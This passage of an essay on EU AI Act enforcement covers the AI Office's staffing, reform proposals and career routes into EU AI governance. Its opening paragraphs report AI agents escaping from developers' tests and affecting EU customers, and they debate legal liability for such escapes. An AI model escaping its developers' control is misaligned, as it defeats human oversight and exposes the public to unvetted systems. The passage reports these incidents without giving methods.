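Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes from a test, and thinks the legislators never foresaw such escapes. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not police testing as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions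 OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which reports both positions, adds that the Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The official argues from the law's purpose, since the harm in the EU is the same whether or not the company meant to release the model. Scannell's argument is based on the text, and a company facing a large fine would certainly make it before the Court of Justice. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also support a case that the company failed to assess risk during internal research. That fits the expectation in the Act's preamble that providers evaluate models before release, but it does not remove the exemption.

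If the Court accepts the Commission's reading, officials will have extended the Act's practical reach without new legislation. If it accepts Scannell's reading instead, even a well-staffed AI Office could not punish the next escape of this kind, and the EU would have to amend the Act. Guidelines and codes also cannot create a right for victims to sue for compensation, and Uuk reports that some MEPs want to add liability provisions to close gaps in the Act.

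### Staff and political backing

The unit that supervises the most capable models is small. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put its staff at 36 in July. Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By either count, the unit has roughly one person for each company that received a request in August. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030, about four times as many.

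The Commission can draw on outside help. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. The Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and a tool that lets anyone complain about an AI system it supervises. Outsiders can supply knowledge and evidence, but officials still have to read the files, run the proceedings and defend the decisions in court. The Omnibus has also given them more systems to supervise.

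National authorities are further behind. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a parliamentary research briefing. The number has probably risen since. The delay matters most for high-risk systems, which national authorities will largely supervise. Under the Omnibus, governments have until December 2027 to prepare for that work.

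Even a larger office would need political support. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara told Bertuzzi that the US administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had when the Commission applied its rules on digital markets. The New York Times reported in September that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not yet decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Pressure from Washington may now ease. The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported in November that EU leaders hoped the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections would weaken Donald Trump and make a global agreement on AI more likely.

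Politicians and campaigners also disagree about how the AI Office should use its limited staff. The German MEP Axel Voss hopes it will avoid "niche concerns" and follow the priorities of the officials who regulate platforms. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns against devoting enforcement solely to cyberattacks and loss of control, because the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights. Capable officials can improve investigations, but the Commission's leadership decides which ones they have time for.

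### Zenner and Koomen's proposal for an enforcement agency

Zenner, who listed the Commission's implementation tasks in 2024, now thinks that enforcement needs new law. In *Europe’s Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (2026), Zenner and the analyst Maria Koomen count 171 EU digital laws, enforced by 315 bodies with 597 overlapping mandates. They argue that the EU has made rules faster than it has built the capacity to enforce them.

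Their main objection concerns the Commission's conflicting roles. It proposes digital laws, enforces and evaluates them, and negotiates on trade and security with the governments whose companies it regulates. In 2025, they write, it hesitated over decisions against Apple and Meta while the United States threatened tariffs. In early 2026, von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine on Google that the competition department had already prepared. On this account, more staff would not have helped, because the officials had done their work and a political decision held up the fine.

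Zenner and Koomen also cite uneven enforcement by national data protection authorities. The German authorities issued 416 fines in 2024, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. That comparison has little bearing on GPAI models, because the Commission alone enforces the rules for them. Christoph regards this centralisation as an advantage over data protection law. But if the Commission gives way to outside pressure, no national authority can take over the case.

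Zenner and Koomen propose to begin in 2027 with a Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, modelled on a British body of the same name. It would bring together existing EU bodies for data protection, platforms, competition, cybersecurity and AI, with the Commission as non-voting chair. The members would share evidence and methods and build trust. Zenner and Koomen concede that the forum would have no binding authority and could not neutralise geopolitical pressure. They favour it because it would be cheap and quick to set up, and member states such as Ireland and the Netherlands already run national versions.

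One proposal would turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which mainly runs funding programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency in the EU's 2028–2034 budget period. The new agency could investigate and fine very large online services and providers of general-purpose AI.

Both steps need legislation. The forum would need another omnibus law to amend the relevant digital acts, and the agency would take over powers that the AI Act currently gives to the Commission. The Court of Justice's *Meroni* doctrine is a further obstacle to fully independent agencies because it limits how far EU institutions may delegate discretionary powers. An executive agency may be easier to create because the Commission sets it up to act on its behalf, but its independence would then depend on how much control the Commission kept.

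Christoph argued for using existing powers four months before Zenner and Koomen published their proposal. He argues that the AI Office's first choices will determine whether providers take the Code seriously. The organisations behind the November open letter also want the Commission to use its present powers in full. Early cases would also show whether the obstacle is a shortage of staff, a gap in the Act or political interference, each of which requires a different reform.

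This reply is persuasive about the order of work, but it does not answer the objection about conflicting roles, because the Commission would still decide whether to use the powers. Zenner also works for Voss, who in September called enforcement of the AI Act "not on the level" he would like, so their criticisms are not fully independent. Even on Zenner and Koomen's timetable, the new agency would not exist before 2028, so the Commission will probably have to decide the OpenAI and Anthropic cases with the powers, staff and political leadership it has now.

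## What the advice means for a governance career

People were giving this advice before the AI Act was final. *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU'* lists articles on AI policy careers in the EU going back to 2019, written for readers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. *Main paths to impact in EU AI Policy* (JOMG_Monnet, 2022) appeared on the movement's online forum in December 2022, days after member states agreed their position on the draft law. Its tentative list of options included technical standards and enforcement, but also improving the draft, working on later revisions or on new laws such as the AI Liability Directive, and controlling exports of chipmaking machines.

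In autumn 2023, as negotiators approached a deal on the EU AI Act, the organisers of the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, a training programme, told potential applicants that most of the work would begin after the Act passed. They recommended working on enforcement, standards and guidelines, and expected the authorities to be short of skilled people.

*Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb '24)* (2024) was more emphatic. Its author, who stayed anonymous to protect their reputation, called the AI Office "overall the largest opportunity for impact" and urged readers to join as soon as it opened, because early choices would constrain later ones. The post also recommended legislative work in a future Commissioner's private office, the Commission unit that might propose new AI laws, a national administration or an MEP's staff. The author had seen governments such as France's resist the GPAI rules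 late in the negotiations, and wanted people inside to keep up the pressure.

In June 2024, FLI published *Why work at the EU AI Office?* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its website about the Act. The article mainly argues that the Office can compel companies to correct or withdraw a model, whereas the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States cannot. It also expects the Office to offer early chances to lead because it is growing, but concedes that working there is "probably not for everyone".

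The advisers gave all of this advice before the Act entered into force in August 2024, so they were forecasting which jobs would exist and when. None of them told readers to avoid working on legislation.

### Jobs at the AI Office

The Commission's largest recent call for applicants covers about 40 posts in 2027, all for enforcing the Act. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) divides them into four profiles, mainly for the units responsible for compliance and AI safety:

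| Profile | Typical work | What the call asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist | Evaluating models, investigating possible infringements | Skills in an area such as model evaluation, security, auditing or AI hardware |
| Legal officer | Legal analysis, investigations, drafting guidelines and secondary legislation | A law degree, plus two years' relevant experience with a master's or three with a bachelor's |
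| Operations specialist | Tracking dealings with providers, preparing briefings | Experience of coordination, project management or institutional procedures |
| Paralegal | Legal research, case files, deadlines | A post-secondary diploma and two years' relevant experience |

Lawyers need practical experience of compliance checks, audits or investigations, but it can come from competition or product safety law, whether they worked for an authority or advised companies. The legal work also overlaps with other kinds of implementation. A separate vacancy notice for a legal officer, the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), lists contributing to codes of practice and standards among the duties.

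Every applicant must be an EU citizen with a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. Recruits must also pass CAST, a general test for contract staff, but they only need to have registered for it when they apply. Contracts run for one year at first, and the Commission can extend them to a maximum of six. The legal officer post begins with nine months' probation.

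Pay is good by most standards, though poor by those of the AI industry. *The AI Office is hiring*, a notice on artificialintelligenceact.eu about technology specialist posts in 2024, estimated net pay at about €4,180 a month for someone with two years' experience who moves to Brussels with a partner. For someone with more than five years' experience and two small children, the estimate was about €6,170. The anonymous author's estimate of about $3,000 after tax was probably too low for people who move from abroad.

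Both 2026 calls have closed, the legal officer call on 17 August and the larger one on 8 September. CAST registration is always open, and recruiters search the database when they have a vacancy. The 40 posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Commission has reserved the right to postpone or cancel them.

### Hiring against the targets

According to FLI's June 2024 page, the AI Office was meant to have 140 staff. Sixty already worked at the Commission, which hoped to recruit the other 80 by the end of 2025. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, reported that the Office had just over 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. In 2026 the Commission told Parliament that the Office had more than 140. The Office therefore met its original target, perhaps a few months late, but seems to have fallen short of the roughly 160 it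 later planned. If the 2027 posts are additional and the Commission fills them all, the Office will have about 180 staff. Axel Voss has argued that the compliance and safety units alone need at least 200.

Senior posts took much longer to fill. In June 2024, the Office had neither a head of AI safety nor a chief scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to lead the safety unit only in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025). Alessandro Abate became lead scientific adviser around the time enforcement began in August 2026, about twenty months after applications closed.

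Transformer describes several causes. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The citizenship rule excludes many specialists, and Siddhi Pal of Interface said that the pool of European AI talent was "very small" to begin with. There is also political pressure to balance nationalities, although the Commission's 2026 notice only encourages applicants from 14 underrepresented countries and reserves no posts for them. Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles and can pay above normal civil service rates. It had about 250 staff by August 2025, and at least two people had left the AI Office to join it that year.

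Advisers still direct people to this work despite these difficulties. In 2026 the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* advertised the Commission's job openings. *European Union, AI Office*, a page on the job board of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists the Office among the nonprofit's recommended employers.

### Routes outside the AI Office

People have the most time to join national authorities, since many are still getting ready and the main high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027. The anonymous author expected these authorities to play "an enormous role" and gave the Dutch data protection authority as an example. The fellowship organisers had suggested joining such an authority early and moving to AI work once it began. Each country sets its own entry requirements and pay. A national authority is probably the best route into enforcement for people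 who do not want to live in Brussels, but it offers little contact with the developers of the most capable models.

Standards work looked like the route that would close soonest. In February 2024, the anonymous author expected the relevant discussions to last about another year and recommended this route only to people who could "enter the discussion right now". The warning was reasonable, because national standards bodies usually appoint the experts and a newcomer needs time to gain their confidence. The standards were late, so the work has lasted well beyond the author's estimate, but someone starting in late 2026 would probably still find many of the main choices already made. Standards for GPAI models may provide another chance to take part later. People usually participate with an employer's support, so this route suits engineers and auditors who already have a job in the field better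 than people looking for one.

The Scientific Panel suits established researchers. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required a PhD or equivalent experience and a record of scientific impact. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which leaves up to 12 of the 60 seats for other nationalities. Members receive expenses, but the Commission pays for their work only when it appoints them to a task the AI Office has requested.

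Panel members can have considerable influence for a part-time role. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets a simple majority of the panel send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. With the support of a third of the panel, a member in charge of a task can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, though the Office may refuse. Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced the two-year appointments on 1 June 2026. Qualified candidates who missed a seat went on a reserve list, so new applicants will probably have to wait until 2028.

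The Advisory Forum is mainly open to organisations, so an individual would normally take part as an employee of a member organisation. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page reports more than 700 applications for 174 places, with two-year terms, renewable once. Membership is unpaid, according to CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum*, and the Commission sought members with a proven record in AI-related work. Applications for the forum also closed in September 2025.

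Think tanks and advocacy groups have no common entry requirements, and they are the most accessible route for people without EU citizenship. Their staff write consultation responses, analyse drafts and propose ways to enforce the rules. Many newcomers arrive through the Talos Fellowship, the current name of the programme whose organisers were recruiting in 2023. Fellows take an eight-week course and spend a week in Brussels, and some then get a paid placement of four to six months. The Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* says that Talos funds the placements, so hosts don't have to pay the junior researchers they take on. Talos strongly prefers EU citizens because they can later take jobs that others cannot.

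This route is still open. In a 2026 job notice, Talos Network called Europe's AI governance field "still thin" and said it planned to start a programme for founders of new organisations in February 2027. It has also planned a fellowship for people with at least ten years' professional experience.

### What the Talos figures measure

Talos Network reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. These roles include jobs at the Commission, think tanks and Britain's AI Security Institute, so the figure doesn't show how many alumni joined the AI Office or found work on the AI Act.

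It also has no comparison group. Talos selects applicants who already want this kind of career, and some of them would have found such jobs without the fellowship. A better test would be to follow applicants whom Talos narrowly rejected and count how many found similar work. Talos also cites a 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours in which AI safety organisations ranked it second as a source of policy talent. The survey is evidence that employers like the fellows, but it is weaker evidence that the fellowship made them employable.

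Talos published these figures in a fundraising post, and one reader raised the more basic question of whether fellows do more to reduce existential risk from AI than "the counterfactual hire", the person who would otherwise have got the job. Talos had listed its main uncertainties, including whether government placements achieve more than think tank ones, but had left this one out.

The displacement objection may apply less to funded placements. Talos budgets €20,000 for a six-month junior placement, and the fellow displaces nobody if the host could not have paid for the post itself. The objection applies again when the placement ends and the fellow competes for a permanent job.

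Some of the advisers have an interest in the advice. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the page recommending the AI Office and is one of the organisations where Talos places fellows. FLI's *Talos Network* (2026) records a $129,000 grant to the fellowship. FLI also funds the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, as the outlet disclosed in its article on the Office's hiring. Tarbell and Talos were once a single organisation, Training for Good, according to Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*. Readers can check the job requirements and vacancies against the Commission's own notices, but they depend largely on organisations that train, fund or employ the people who follow the advice for the claim that these careers do a lot of good.

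### Objections and replies

Replaceability matters most in jobs that attract many good applicants. A new hire adds little if the Commission would otherwise have hired someone almost as capable, but adds a year's work if the post would have stayed empty for a year. The AI Office's long vacancies suggest that some technical specialists are hard to replace. But a vacancy can also last because the hiring procedure is slow, in which case another applicant wouldn't shorten it. Since some applicants drop out while waiting, those willing to wait are more valuable than the number of applications suggests.

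Someone with unusual priorities, such as a particular concern about loss of control or discrimination, may also raise questions that an equally competent colleague would not. But junior officials have limited freedom to act on such concerns.

Institutional delays affect people's influence as well as recruitment. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to select the Advisory Forum's members. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* points out that the Forum therefore had no say in the Digital Omnibus or in the guidelines on the bans and high-risk systems that the Commission was preparing in early 2026. Delay also keeps some opportunities open, as it did for standards, but that doesn't help someone who wanted to influence a text the Commission has already finished.

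Doubts about the EU's influence over frontier AI are harder to answer. The EU has few leading developers, so JOMG_Monnet expected most of the Act's benefit to come from its effect on companies elsewhere. For that to happen, private companies that sell in the EU have to build the most advanced systems, and the Act has to change how they develop them. Those changes must also make the systems safer, or slow development enough for safety research and better regulation to catch up. If a military project built the most advanced systems instead, the Act might not affect it.

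Most of the leading American developers sell in the EU, so the AI Office has legal authority over them. FLI's Risto Uuk told Transformer that frontier developers were interested in using the Code as a worldwide baseline. There is much less evidence that the rules have made any model safer. People who can work in the United States or Britain should also weigh the options there. JOMG_Monnet explicitly left out any comparison with AI policy careers in the United States.

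Expertise in a single law can also lose value quickly if the law changes, as parts of the Act did under the Omnibus. JOMG_Monnet replies that experience of regulating one technology carries over to others, such as biotechnology. The Commission's hiring criteria partly support this, since lawyers from competition and product safety are eligible. Staff who can investigate a company or evaluate a model can probably use those skills elsewhere. Someone who mainly offers detailed knowledge of the Act's articles is in a weaker position, especially since AI Office contracts last at most six years.

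Some people may do more good in public advocacy. The forum post *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act* recommended working in standards bodies and EU offices. One reader agreed but thought many readers might have more impact through campaigning and communications. That argument is stronger now that political hesitation is one of the main obstacles to enforcement.

### Whom the advice suits

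The advice is best for EU citizens who can evaluate or secure AI models, and for lawyers who have already investigated companies. They meet the AI Office's requirements, and the Office has struggled to find technical staff. They also need enough savings or a tolerant enough employer to wait several months for a one-year contract. Anyone interested should register for CAST now, because the next call may be open for only a few weeks.

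Recent graduates will find it harder to enter the Office directly, because even the paralegal profile requires two years' experience. A fellowship, a think tank or a national authority is a more realistic start, and the anonymous author notes that people often move between institutions in Brussels. Established academics can do useful work without changing careers, but should plan for the next Scientific Panel and avoid contracts with AI companies in the meantime.

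The advice is a poor fit for people who want to argue publicly about what the rules should be, since officials must protect confidential information and apply the law as it stands. It also doesn't suit someone who mainly wants a right that the Act does not contain, such as compensation for victims. That person would do better in an MEP's office, a national ministry or a campaign. Most people without EU citizenship cannot work at the AI Office and should look to think tanks or to institutes in other countries.
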